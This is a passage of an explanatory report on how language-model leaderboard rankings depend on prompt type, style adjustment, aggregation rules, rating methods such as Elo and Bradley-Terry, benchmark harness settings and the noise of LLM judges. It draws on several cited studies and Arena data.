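A single rating averages over whatever prompts people submit. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-turbo judge the answers. GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b on 53% of prompts asking for film recommendations and 97% of those about programming games in Python. These win rates correspond to rating leads of about 20 points and nearly 600 points.

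Arena publishes separate boards for some kinds of prompts. On 22 November, Carbon led the software and IT board by 1 point instead of 7. Boards with fewer votes have wider intervals. On the board for multi-turn conversations, the leader had 605 votes and a margin of ±25, and the third-place model could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 11th.

A contextual Bradley-Terry model uses all the votes at once. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* gives each model a strength that varies with the prompt:

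strength of model i on prompt x = β_0i + x · β_i

where x lists features of the prompt, β_0i is the model's general strength and β_i is how much each feature helps or hurts it. Rank intervals then come from the differences between models at a given x. The researchers applied this to ten models and about 140,000 Arena votes, each with tags such as "code" or "creativity". These are the estimated ranks for prompts with a single tag, with marginal 95% intervals in brackets:

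| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Problem solving | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–8) | 3 (1–7) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 2 (1–8) | 1 (1–7) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1–1) | 9 (6–10) | 2 (1–7) |
| Amazon Nova | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10–10) | 8 (2–10) | 8 (1–10) | 9 (7–10) |

Grok-4 was first on specific requests and between sixth and tenth on problem solving, so no single rank would describe it well. Most of the other changes in the table are within the intervals. Ten models and ten tags make 100 intervals, and about five of them could miss the true rank even if the method works as intended.

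The single-tag prompts are also partly hypothetical, because real prompts often have several tags. The researchers' example, a request for brand names, has three. Ranking models on a prompt that is only "specific" therefore assumes that the effects of tags are additive. The study also split multi-turn conversations into separate comparisons and treated them as independent, which probably makes the intervals too narrow.

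Predictions become less reliable for unusual prompts. In a smaller analysis of five models, rank intervals widened as prompts grew longer. For extremely long prompts, they covered all five positions because the data did not show that length affected any two models differently.

### Formatting and length

Voters may also respond to an answer's appearance. A style adjustment adds the differences in presentation between the two answers to the formula:

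log-odds that i beats j = β_i − β_j + Σ_f γ_f × (difference in feature f)

The fitted β's estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same measured style. Arena publishes leaderboards with and without such an adjustment.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 decisive votes in French from Compar:IA, a government-run site that works like Arena. With all the features in the formula together, an increase of one standard deviation was associated with 17% higher odds of winning for varied vocabulary, the strongest positive association, 11% for bold text and 8% for length. These equal about 27, 18 and 14 rating points, compared with the 29 points that separate first from tenth place on Arena. The features tend to occur together, so the figures for bold text and length depend on what else is in the formula.

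The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose answers use heavy formatting, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. On the site's live leaderboard in July, turning on the site's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. These changes are much larger than the rank spreads on most leaderboards, because a confidence interval covers only the sampling error under one chosen formula.

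Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking is a better guide to ability. They compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that do not rely on votes. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, though every interval for the change included zero. The correlation with the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything.

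Clear structure may be part of what makes an answer good, so the adjustment may remove real quality along with the bias. Separating the two would require an experiment that varies the formatting while keeping the content fixed. Until someone runs one, the recommendation to publish both rankings side by side is sound. If a model ranks high on only one of them, its position depends partly on whether the ranking adjusts for style.

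### A few human votes and many machine votes

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, while a language model can judge thousands of pairs in an afternoon. The risk is that the machine's preferences differ from people's. Prediction-powered ranking uses a small set of comparisons judged by both to correct a large set judged only by the machine. For each AI model, Chatzi and colleagues estimate

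human win rate ≈ λ × (machine's rate, large set) + (human rate − λ × machine's rate, small set)

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the machine's votes count, and at 0 they have no effect. Suppose the machine votes for model A in 60% of comparisons in the large set. In the small set, the machine votes for A in 61% of comparisons and people vote for A in 57%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 60 + 57 − 61, or 56%.

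Chatzi and colleagues tested this on 12 models with Arena votes. In the main experiment, people judged 990 comparisons and a machine judged 6,336, including the same 990. The results were checked against a ranking based on human votes for all 6,336. With GPT-4's votes alone, the rank intervals were narrow but often wrong, and the most likely position differed from the human ranking for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. Adding the 990 human votes reduced this to 3 of 12. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave a better balance of interval width and accuracy than the 990 human votes alone, but the third machine judge, GPT-3.5, did not.

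The saving in human votes is modest unless the machine agrees closely with people. With the best λ, the variance of a win rate falls to

1 − ρ² × N / (N + n)

of its value with human votes alone, where n is the number of comparisons judged by both, N is the number judged only by the machine, and ρ is the correlation between their verdicts. Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with Arena's voters 76% of the time. For evenly matched models, that implies a correlation of about 0.51, which would make the 990 human votes worth about 1,270. The true gain may be smaller, because their test paired strong models with much weaker ones, which makes agreement easier.

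The rank intervals could also be narrower and keep their guarantee. Chatzi and colleagues use a chi-squared region, as Chiang and colleagues did, so with 12 models, a difference between two models must exceed 4.6 standard errors to count as resolved. Dividing the error rate equally among the 66 pairs would lower that threshold to 3.4.

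## Ranking the same results by another rule

A leaderboard operator has to choose a rule for ranking models from their results, such as averaging scores or counting wins. Two operators with identical results can therefore publish different rankings. The intervals described so far don't cover that difference, because each one is calculated using a single rule.

### Measuring how much a ranking changes

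The simplest measure of how much a ranking changes under another rule is whether the same model stays first. A buyer with a shortlist may care more about how many of the top k models remain in the top k.

Kendall's tau covers the whole list by comparing every pair of models. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, define it as

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

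Kendall's tau (τ) is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If no models are tied, the share of model pairs whose order flips between the two rankings is (1 − τ) / 2, so a tau of 0.8 means 10% of pairs flipped.

Tau gives equal weight to flips at the top and bottom of the table. If the tenth of 100 models moves to first place, only 9 of the 4,950 pairs flip and tau is still 0.996. Some papers instead report Spearman's correlation, which is based on squared differences in rank and has no fixed conversion to a share of flipped pairs.

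### Six rules for two models

Suppose model X scores 90, 60 and 60 on three benchmarks, and model Y scores 70, 62 and 62.

| Rule | What it calculates | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Average score | 70.0 | 64.7 |
| Median score | Middle score | 60 | 62 |
| Mean rank | Average position on each benchmark | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Mean win rate | Average share of rivals beaten | 33% | 67% |
| Borda count | One point per rival beaten on each benchmark | 1 | 2 |
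| Pairwise majority | Benchmarks won against this rival | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

X leads only on the mean score, where its 20-point advantage on one benchmark outweighs its 2-point deficits on two others. A buyer should prefer X if that advantage matters more to them than slightly worse performance on two other kinds of work. Ranking by the mean also treats a point as worth the same on every benchmark, which is doubtful when one measures accuracy and another speed.

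The benchmark with the widest spread of scores has the most influence on the mean. Rules based on ranks give every benchmark equal influence, even one on which all the models score nearly the same. If twenty models score within a point of each other on a benchmark, a few lucky answers can move a model ten places on it and substantially change the model's win rate, while barely changing its mean score.

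### Adding models that should not matter

If we add two models, P and Q, that each score 80, 50 and 50, X beats all three rivals on the first benchmark and two of three on each of the others, for a win rate of 7 out of 9. Y loses to all three on the first benchmark and beats all three on the other two, for 6 out of 9. X overtakes Y on win rate, mean rank and Borda count, although neither model's scores have changed. This happens because P and Q score between X and Y on the first benchmark, which moves Y from second to fourth there.

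In social choice theory, which studies voting rules, a rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if the order of two candidates does not depend on who else is running. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to leaderboards by treating datasets as voters and models as candidates. Mean win rate lacks this property, and so does the Borda count, which ranks models in the same order as mean win rate when there are no ties. Pairwise majority has it because it compares two models using only their own results. Mean and median scores have it for the same reason, unless the operator first rescales the scores against the best and worst models on the leaderboard.

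Pairwise majority may not produce an order. If three benchmarks rank three models as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three benchmarks. Gordienko and colleagues checked for such cycles on MMLU, with 22 models and 57 subjects, and on BIG-Bench Hard, with 4,507 models and 24 tasks, each a set of questions. In both cases one model beat every rival on a majority of the subjects or tasks, so cycles did not affect first place.

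HELM, a suite of language model benchmarks from Stanford, originally ranked models by mean win rate because its tests report different kinds of scores. Its 2025 edition, HELM Capabilities, switched to mean scores because win rates depended on which models were included and were sensitive to small changes in scores.

Win rate has an advantage that HELM gave up, which is that it is harder to game. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many datasets a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to first place. They assumed that training gives a perfect score on the chosen datasets and changes nothing else. These are the figures for the median model:

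| Rule | MMLU, of 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, of 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

When models are ranked by mean score, raising one hard subject from 30% to 100% adds 70 points to a model's total, which can offset many small deficits on other subjects. The same jump improves a model's win rate only through the models it overtakes on that subject.

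However, the median model is far from first place, and the developers most tempted to cheat have models close to the top. On MMLU, about three of the 22 models would need training on five subjects or fewer to rank first by mean score, and about one would by win rate. These counts include the current leader, which needs no training, so the evidence about close contenders comes from two or three models.

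### When the rules must agree

Some of these rules cannot disagree if the data are complete. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, prove that mean rank, mean win rate and Bradley-Terry ratings give the same order when every model has a result on every task. With M models,

mean win rate = 1 − (mean rank − 1) / (M − 1)

so sorting by either gives the same list. For Bradley-Terry, the proof relies on the fitted strengths reproducing each model's number of wins. If all models face the same opponents equally often, a stronger model has a higher predicted chance against every shared opponent. It must therefore have more wins, and a higher win rate.

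Bradley-Terry ratings therefore have the same weakness as win rates, because adding models can change the order of those already ranked. With only X and Y ranked, Y leads by 120 rating points. After P and Q are added, X leads by about 75 points. The fitted formula then gives X a 61% chance of beating Y, even though Y beat X on two of the three benchmarks.

On a single benchmark with right-or-wrong tasks, mean score, win rate with ties as half-wins, Borda count with shared points and pairwise majority all give the same ranking, which here runs from A to E. For example, A solved 43 tasks that B failed, and B solved 35 that A failed. The difference of eight is also the difference between their totals, 296 and 288. The same holds for every pair, so the rules must agree and no cycle is possible. The median can't separate the five models, because they all get more than half the tasks right. The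 other rules can disagree only when score differences vary in size, results are missing, or models faced different opponents.

### The size of the gaps

Shchur and colleagues publish two rankings of 21 forecasting models. One uses win rates. The other uses a skill score, which measures how much a model reduces the error of a simple baseline forecast:

skill score = 1 − geometric mean of (model's error / baseline's error)

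With a geometric mean, halving the error on one task cancels out doubling it on another. The choice of baseline does not affect the ranking, except through the limits on extreme ratios.

Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies*, ranked 14 algorithms that recommend products or films, using 89 datasets. They compared Bradley-Terry with mean scores and with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats each dataset's ranking as a series of choices: the best algorithm, then the best of the rest, and so on. Counting flips in the published rankings gives:

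| Results | Rules compared | Pairs flipped | Leader | Changes in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic forecasts | Win rate, skill score | 12 of 210 (6%) | Same | 1 |
| Point forecasts | Win rate, skill score | 7 of 210 (3%) | Same | 1 |
| Recommenders, all datasets | Bradley-Terry, mean score | 9 of 91 (10%) | Changes | 0 |
| Recommenders, non-sequential datasets | Bradley-Terry, mean score | 9 of 91 (10%) | Changes | 0 |
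| Recommenders, all datasets | Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce | 4 of 91 (4%) | Same | 0 |

On probabilistic forecasts, the forecasting method AutoETS has a win rate of 33%, well above the baseline's 20%, but its skill score is −27%, which means its typical error is 27% higher than the baseline's. It probably produces reasonable forecasts on many tasks and very bad ones on a few, which a win rate can hide. The skill score is the better measure for a shop that one bad forecast could ruin.

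Scoring point forecasts instead of probabilistic ones matters about as much in these data. It reverses the order of 15 of the 210 pairs when both rankings use win rate. Changing the weights matters less. Among twelve leading and representative models, giving the seven subject areas equal weight reverses 1 of 66 pairs in the win-rate ranking, and giving equal weight to each data frequency (hourly, daily, weekly and so on) reverses 3.

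In the recommender study, the linear method EASEr has the highest mean score, but Bradley-Terry ranks it fifth overall and fourth on the non-sequential datasets, where the order of a user's past choices carries little information. EASEr probably wins by a lot on some datasets and loses by a little on many, which would explain the difference. Grishina and colleagues instead attribute such differences to Bradley-Terry's allowance for the strength of opponents, but that cannot be the reason when the data are complete, because all the algorithms then face the same opponents.

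They also tested which ranking is more useful on new data by setting aside ten datasets in each of five runs. The leader by mean score was the best algorithm on 2% of those datasets, and the Bradley-Terry leader was the best on 24%. The choice of rule hardly mattered for a shortlist of five, since the top five from either ranking contained, on average, 3.3 of the true top five. This test measures only how often an algorithm wins, so a user who cares about the size of the gains might still prefer the mean.

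Neither rule's overall ranking closely matches the rankings on individual datasets. The average tau between the overall ranking and the ranking on one dataset was 0.567 for Bradley-Terry and 0.542 for the mean, so the two rankings disagreed on the order of about 22% and 23% of pairs, respectively. Variation between datasets reverses far more pairs than the choice of rule does.

### Missing results

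If X has no result on the first benchmark, its mean falls from 70 to 60 and Y takes the lead. X is no worse than before, but its mean now leaves out the benchmark with the highest scores. Similarly, a model's mean can rise if it has no result on a hard benchmark. Adding scores instead of averaging them creates a different problem by treating every missing result as zero.

If every model has a score on every dataset, ranking by sum and ranking by mean must give the same order. In the recommender study, the two orders match on the non-sequential datasets but not on all 89, where EASEr is first by mean and fourth by sum. Some results must therefore be missing from the full collection, and EASEr's first place by mean may partly depend on which results are missing.

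To measure how missing results affect rankings, Grishina and colleagues deleted some results at random and ranked the algorithms again. They checked each ranking by taking three algorithms at a time and counting how often their order held on individual datasets. With the full data, the order held for 51% of triplets under Bradley-Terry and 49% under the mean. As more results went missing, the figure fell quickly for means and sums but stayed almost constant for Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce. Those two models compare algorithms only on datasets where both have results, so a dataset's difficulty gives neither algorithm an advantage.

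In practice, though, results are seldom missing at random. An algorithm may run out of memory on the largest datasets, or a developer may publish only flattering results. Bradley-Terry cannot correct for this, because the missing comparisons are the ones the model would have lost.

Operators can also fill in scores that are missing or unusable. When a forecasting model crashes on a task, Shchur and colleagues give it the baseline's score. When a model has trained on a task's data, they use the score of an older model that had not trained on it. As a check, they dropped the ten tasks affected by such training and left out one model with too many affected tasks. The order of the other models did not change.

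### Elo and Glicko

Models on a voting site face different opponents, and some have far more contests than others. Arena originally used Elo ratings for such data. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, give the update after each contest as

new rating = old rating + k × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and k controls the size of the step.

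Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose two models start at 1000 with k = 32 and face each other twice, winning once each. After the first contest, the winner has 1016 points and the loser has 984. The lower-rated model then wins the second, which moves the ratings by about 17.5 points instead of 16 and leaves that model about 3 points ahead. Bradley-Terry would rate the two equally. Giving recent results more weight makes sense for chess players because their skill changes, but a fixed AI model doesn't improve between votes.

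Glicko adds a rating deviation, σ, which measures how uncertain a rating is and shrinks as contests accumulate. It multiplies the rating gap by

g(σ) = 1 / √(1 + 3q²σ² / π²), with q = ln 10 / 400

before calculating the expected result, where σ is the opponent's deviation. Against an opponent with a deviation of 350 points, a 100-point lead counts as 67. Against one with a deviation of 50, it counts as 99.

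Daynauth and colleagues applied these methods, plain win rates and a Markov chain to two sets of human votes. In the Markov chain, an imaginary walker moves between models, usually towards the winner of a randomly chosen contest, and the most visited model ranks first. One dataset, SLAM, has 11 models with between 501 and 529 contests each. The other, from Arena, has 57 models with between 954 and 30,416. Spearman's correlations with the Bradley-Terry ranking were:

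| Method | SLAM, balanced | Arena, uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Elo | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Glicko | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Markov chain | 0.97 | 0.81 |

With 11 models, a correlation of 0.99 means that one pair of neighbouring models swapped places, and 0.98 means that two pairs did. Bradley-Terry and win rate therefore almost agree when the contests are almost balanced, as the proof in *fev-bench* suggests they should. The larger differences on the Arena data are consistent with its uneven contests, though the two datasets also differ in their models and voters.

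Daynauth and colleagues found that no method was best on every test. They took triples of models in which one usually beat another, which usually beat a third, and counted how often each method's ranking kept that order. On the Arena data, Bradley-Terry did so for 77% of triples, Elo for 68% and Glicko for 57%. But Elo was best at predicting how many contests each model would win in held-out data, scoring 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.88 for Glicko and 0.82 for Bradley-Terry.

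The prediction result is puzzling because Elo and Bradley-Terry use the same formula for the chance of winning, and Bradley-Terry chooses the strengths that best fit the past votes. Daynauth and colleagues attribute the result to uneven contests and lopsided records, but the handling of ties could also be responsible. If the fit excludes ties but the test counts them as contests, Bradley-Terry will predict too many wins for strong models.

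They advise against Elo, which remained unstable even after more than 1,000 reshufflings of the votes and was sensitive to k. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley-Terry elsewhere. The case against Elo is strong for models that don't change, but the case for Glicko is weaker because it rests partly on the puzzling prediction scores, and because an operator can instead handle models with little data by publishing Bradley-Terry ratings with proper intervals.

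### Ties and judges

In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) ranked models from the verdicts of language model judges, once counting ties as half-wins and once dropping them. Both rules gave the same order on three public datasets. On a fourth, with 45 models and about 36,000 comparisons, two of the 990 pairs of models swapped places (0.2%). This agrees with the Arena boards described earlier, where dropping ties changed the ratings much more than the ranks.

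Weighting the judges made more difference. The formula, like OSCAR's, multiplies the gap between two models' strengths by the judge's sensitivity, γ. Ordinary Bradley-Terry sets every γ to 1. On answers from 20 older Arena models, compared by ten judges, estimating γ reversed the order of 13 of the 190 model pairs (7%) and moved GPT-4 from third place to first.

GPT-4's new lead over Claude-v1 is tiny, with strengths of 0.728 and 0.725 and a margin of about 0.21 on each. The evidence for weighting comes from further down the table. With weighting, the ranking's Spearman correlation with a ranking from human votes rose from 0.970 to 0.996.

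A low weight does not always mean that a judge is bad at recognising quality. In another experiment by Xu, Tan and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B received a sensitivity of only 0.05, while the best judge received 3.5. Liu and colleagues found that the DeepSeek judge also had an extreme position bias. Unlike OSCAR, the formula used by Xu, Tan and colleagues has no term for position, so position bias can lower a judge's estimated sensitivity.

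### Comparisons that contradict each other

A single judge's verdicts can go in circles, just as voters' preferences can. The more circles the data contain, the more the order depends on how a particular rule breaks them. If a judge has compared every pair of n items once and s_i is the number of rivals that item i beat,

number of circles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

The coefficient of consistency, ζ, is 1 minus the number of circular triples divided by the largest number possible. It is 1 when no triples are circular. For a judge that tosses coins, a quarter of all triples are circular and ζ is close to 0.

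Pokharel and colleagues tested this on a different ranking problem, in which language models decided which homeless households and which emergency patients should get help first. In simulations where the true order was known, rankings were more accurate when consistency was higher, and they report that this held for every rule they used to combine the comparisons.

Real judges could be stable without being consistent. Of three small open models used as judges, Qwen gave the most similar rankings from run to run on all four datasets but had the lowest consistency (ζ) on three of them. Llama had the highest ζ on all four. A judge that repeats the same contradictions will produce a repeatable ranking, but another rule might rank the models differently from the same verdicts.

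Pokharel and colleagues recommend having the judge compare every pair in a small sample before ranking the full set. They used 30 items, which required 435 comparisons. If ζ is low, more comparisons will not remove the contradictions. If ζ is high but the ranking changes between runs, more comparisons should help.

### Rules that count uncertainty

Fuzzy indices and expected ranks also rank models from the same results. We can compare them directly on the earlier example, where models A to E attempted 400 tasks each and F attempted 50 and solved 38.

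| Rule | Leader | Place of F | Pairs flipped from the plain sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | F | 1 | – |
| Fuzzy centroid | F | 1 | 0 of 15 |
| Liou-Wang index, most pessimistic setting | A | 2 | 1 of 15 |
| Expected rank, flat prior | A | 2 | 1 of 15 |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | A | 4 | 3 of 15 |

A and F have almost the same expected rank, 1.90 and 1.93. Every pair that changes order between rules includes F. The fuzzy centroid gives the same order as the plain score, and the pessimistic fuzzy index gives the same order as the statistical expected rank. In this example, the order therefore depends on how a rule treats F's wide error, not on whether the rule is fuzzy or statistical.

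## When votes, test settings or judges change

The ranking rules compared so far all start from existing results. Different votes, test settings or judges would have produced different results, and a confidence interval covers only the variation from random sampling.

### A lead that rests on two votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes a Bradley-Terry ranking. Testing every possible set would take far too long, so they use a shortcut:

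1. Fit ratings to all the votes and choose a pair of models, starting with the closest.
2. Estimate how much the gap between the two would change without each vote.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the higher model ahead.
4. Refit all the ratings and check whether the order has changed.

In the notation used earlier for Bradley-Terry intervals, the standard estimate for step 2 is

change in gap ≈ −(y − p) × cᵀ H⁻¹ x

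where c has +1 for the leading model, −1 for its rival and zeros elsewhere. The term y − p measures how surprising the result was. If a strong model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a loss counts for 0.95 and a win for only 0.05, so upsets have the most influence. Because of the refit in step 4, every change the method reports is real. It can still miss some, since several votes may matter together when none seems to matter alone.

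The Chatbot Arena data in this study contain 57,477 votes, which date from 2023 and early 2024, judging by the models in them. Two versions of GPT-4 led the ranking, GPT-4-1106-preview from November 2023 and GPT-4-0125-preview from January 2024. Removing two votes swapped them. According to the paper's detailed account, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost both contests to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. (Huang and colleagues name each version as the original leader in different places. Removing a model's losses can only raise its rating, so on that account GPT-4-0125-preview must have been second.)

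| Data | Votes or games | Removals that change the leader | Share | Leader survives random 1% removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 77% of trials |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% | 100% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 100% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 100% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 100% |

MT-bench has expert votes on six models from 2023, and there it took 92 removals to put Claude-v1 ahead of GPT-4.

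The last column shows how different a worst-case removal is from a random one, and how close the two GPT-4 versions were. Removing a random 1% of votes typically moves a rating gap by about a tenth of its standard error. Because such removals changed the leader in 23% of trials, the lead must have been only about 0.07 standard errors. None of the rank intervals described earlier would have separated the two models, and a fresh set of votes would have reversed their order almost half the time. When Huang and colleagues deleted every contest involving the second-place model, changing the leader took 38 removals instead of two.

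The percentages exaggerate how much the datasets differ in robustness. If two evenly matched models meet in m direct votes and one leads by z standard errors, overturning the lead takes about z√m removals. A lead of 1.96 standard errors would need 196 removals out of 10,000 votes (2%), but 1,960 out of a million (0.2%). The larger dataset looks ten times as fragile, although the statistical evidence for the leader is the same. The percentages also count votes that involve neither of the top two models. If votes were spread evenly, 60% of those on a six-model board would involve at least one of the top two, compared with 9% on a 45-model board. Expert voters and carefully designed questions may have made MT-bench more robust, as Huang and colleagues suggest, but a clearer leader and a smaller field would produce the same pattern.

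The method is more useful as an audit, because it identifies which votes to inspect. The two influential votes were on prompts about Python packages and C++ projects, and GPT-5.1 judged that most users would have preferred the losing answer. An operator should not simply delete such votes, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives weak models some chance of winning, and removing only their wins would inflate the ratings of strong models.

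New kinds of votes can also move a ranking. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats with a single model. The prompts in these chats are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a correction for each bias to its formula. It warned that scores could "shift slightly" as it added older votes of this kind.

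### One benchmark, 26 settings

A multiple-choice benchmark fixes the questions and the correct answers, but the evaluator still chooses how to present the options and how to read the model's answer. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, August 2026) tested 12 open-weight models under 26 combinations of these choices, using the same 3,679 four-option tasks from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA each time. The models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and their answers involved no randomness.

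Of the settings, 24 combined four prompt formats with six orders of the options. In these, the model wrote its answer and a program read it. The other two settings used likelihood scoring, in which the evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each option's text and takes the most probable option as the model's answer. The evaluator scores each option separately, so their order cannot matter.

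| Answer format | Settings | Leader | Leader's score | Lead, in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with full stops | 6 | gemma4-31b | 87–89% | 158–206 |
| Letters in parentheses | 6 | gemma4-31b | 81–82% | 187–240 |
| Digits | 6 | qwen3-14b | 60–63% | 91–292 |
| Letters with a longer instruction | 6 | gemma4-31b in four, qwen3-14b in two | 74–75% | 7–27 |
| Likelihood | 2 | llama3.3-70b in one, mixtral-8x7b in the other | 61% | 1 and 3 |

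Four models reached first place, but only two had clear leads. If the correlation between models' results is 0.5, the paired standard error of each gap here is 20 to 30 tasks. The leads in the first three rows are at least three standard errors, so the reversal between gemma4-31b and qwen3-14b is much larger than sampling noise. The leads in the last two rows are about one standard error or less.

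Mixtral-8x7b ranked anywhere from 1st to 11th. It came 11th in the reference setting, which used letters with full stops and the original option order. Under likelihood scoring it came first once, by three tasks, and second once, by one task. Those margins are too small to tell whether it belongs first or second, and without the TruthfulQA tasks it never comes first. But its rise to the top two is too large to be noise. Its score hardly changed, at 63% in the reference setting and 61% under likelihood scoring, while gemma4-31b fell from first place to ninth and tenth.

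Option order mattered least. It changed the leader only in the one format where the top two models were nearly tied. To compare the choices, Parupudi varied one at a time, held the others at the reference setting, and counted the tasks that a model solved under every version. The average model solved 75% of the tasks in the reference setting, 60% under all six option orders, 40% under all four prompt formats, and 31% under all three scoring methods (written answers and two kinds of likelihood scoring). Changing the scoring method caused the largest drop, even though it had the fewest versions.

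Replacing the full stops in the option labels with parentheses kept the same leader, but replacing letters with digits changed the leader under all six option orders. The digit prompt also ended with different wording, so the labels may not be the only cause. Models had eight tokens (short pieces of text) for their answers, and the program marked any answer it couldn't read as wrong. Parupudi does not separate these failures from wrong choices. Some of the reversal may therefore reflect how well the models follow an answer format, which has little to do with knowledge but matters to a developer whose software has to read the output.

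Kendall's tau between the reference setting and another setting averaged 0.42, so about 29% of model pairs changed order. That is roughly three times the share that changed order when the recommender study switched from Bradley-Terry ratings to mean scores.

Parupudi also makes the stronger claim that the order of neighbouring models comes from tasks on which their answers are unstable. On average, 95.7% of the gap between neighbours came from tasks where at least one of the two models changed between right and wrong across the 26 settings. But those tasks make up about 95.8% of the benchmark, so a gap spread evenly across all tasks would give about the same figure. Parupudi recommends comparing two models only on tasks where neither model's result changes across the settings. For neighbouring models, this would leave between 72 and 336 of the 3,679 tasks, too few to separate most pairs.

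The sizes of these effects may not carry over to the leading models of 2026, which are much more capable and often reason at length before answering. If a reader considers likelihood scoring unsuitable for chat models and drops the two settings that use it, either of two models would still rank first, depending mainly on the prompt format.

### The same judge, asked again

Repeating an evaluation with the same judge can change many verdicts while barely changing the score. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tested this in October 2026 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares a candidate's answers with those of a baseline model. GPT-4.1 judged the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, the candidate, against those of o3-mini, the baseline. The 500 prompts and both models' answers stayed fixed, and the judge ran at temperature zero, which should make its output as repeatable as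 possible.

The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders and chose from five verdicts, ranging from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Yorke averaged the two verdicts and counted each prompt as a win, a loss or a tie. Three runs with the default instructions gave the candidate 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 points out of 100. On average, 21.2% of prompts changed outcome from one of these runs to another.

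The score stayed steady because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards the candidate and 49 towards the baseline. A net movement of seven is well within what 105 random moves would produce. Most of the unstable prompts were close calls. Among prompts that the judge had scored as exact ties in a separate run, 43% changed outcome, compared with about 5% of those where its preference was clearest.

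When two models are compared, this noise is smaller than the error from having only 500 prompts, and an interval found by resampling prompts already includes it. Ranks are more sensitive to it. Yorke placed the candidate among 27 other models using Arena-Hard's published verdicts, and it ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three identical runs. Several neighbouring models scored within about two points of it. This test repeated the judging only for the candidate's answers, so rerunning the judge for all 28 models could change the ranks further.

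Changing the instructions or the judge changes more outcomes than rerunning the same setup does. To estimate this extra change, Yorke took the share of prompts on which two setups disagreed and subtracted the average share that changed when each setup was rerun. For example, rerunning the default setup changed 21.2% of outcomes, and rerunning a setup that asked for a verdict without reasoning changed 5.6%, for an average of 13.4%. The two setups disagreed on 41.6% of prompts, which is 28.2 points above that average.

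| Change from the default setup | Change in score | Prompts with a different outcome | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the task as coding assistance | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Give only the verdict | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |
| Use Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge | 0.2 either way | 38.3% | 19.0 points |

The last row comes from a less controlled test in May, which used only reruns of the default setup to measure the excess.

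Asking the judge for only a verdict, without reasoning, raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. That setup also dropped some other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause. A shift of four points could move a model several places on a leaderboard with closely spaced scores if the other models kept their old verdicts. If the operator judged every model again in the same way, the ranking would change only where the shift differed between models. This experiment cannot measure that difference because it tested only one candidate.

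The verdict-only setup was also more repeatable, but it may not be more accurate, because Yorke had almost no correct answers to check the verdicts against. The 21.2% is probably high for judges in general, because Yorke chose two models that were almost level. In another study that Yorke cites, four judges changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts on reruns. The section on safety rankings covers further problems with judges of harmful answers.

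### Choosing which model to submit

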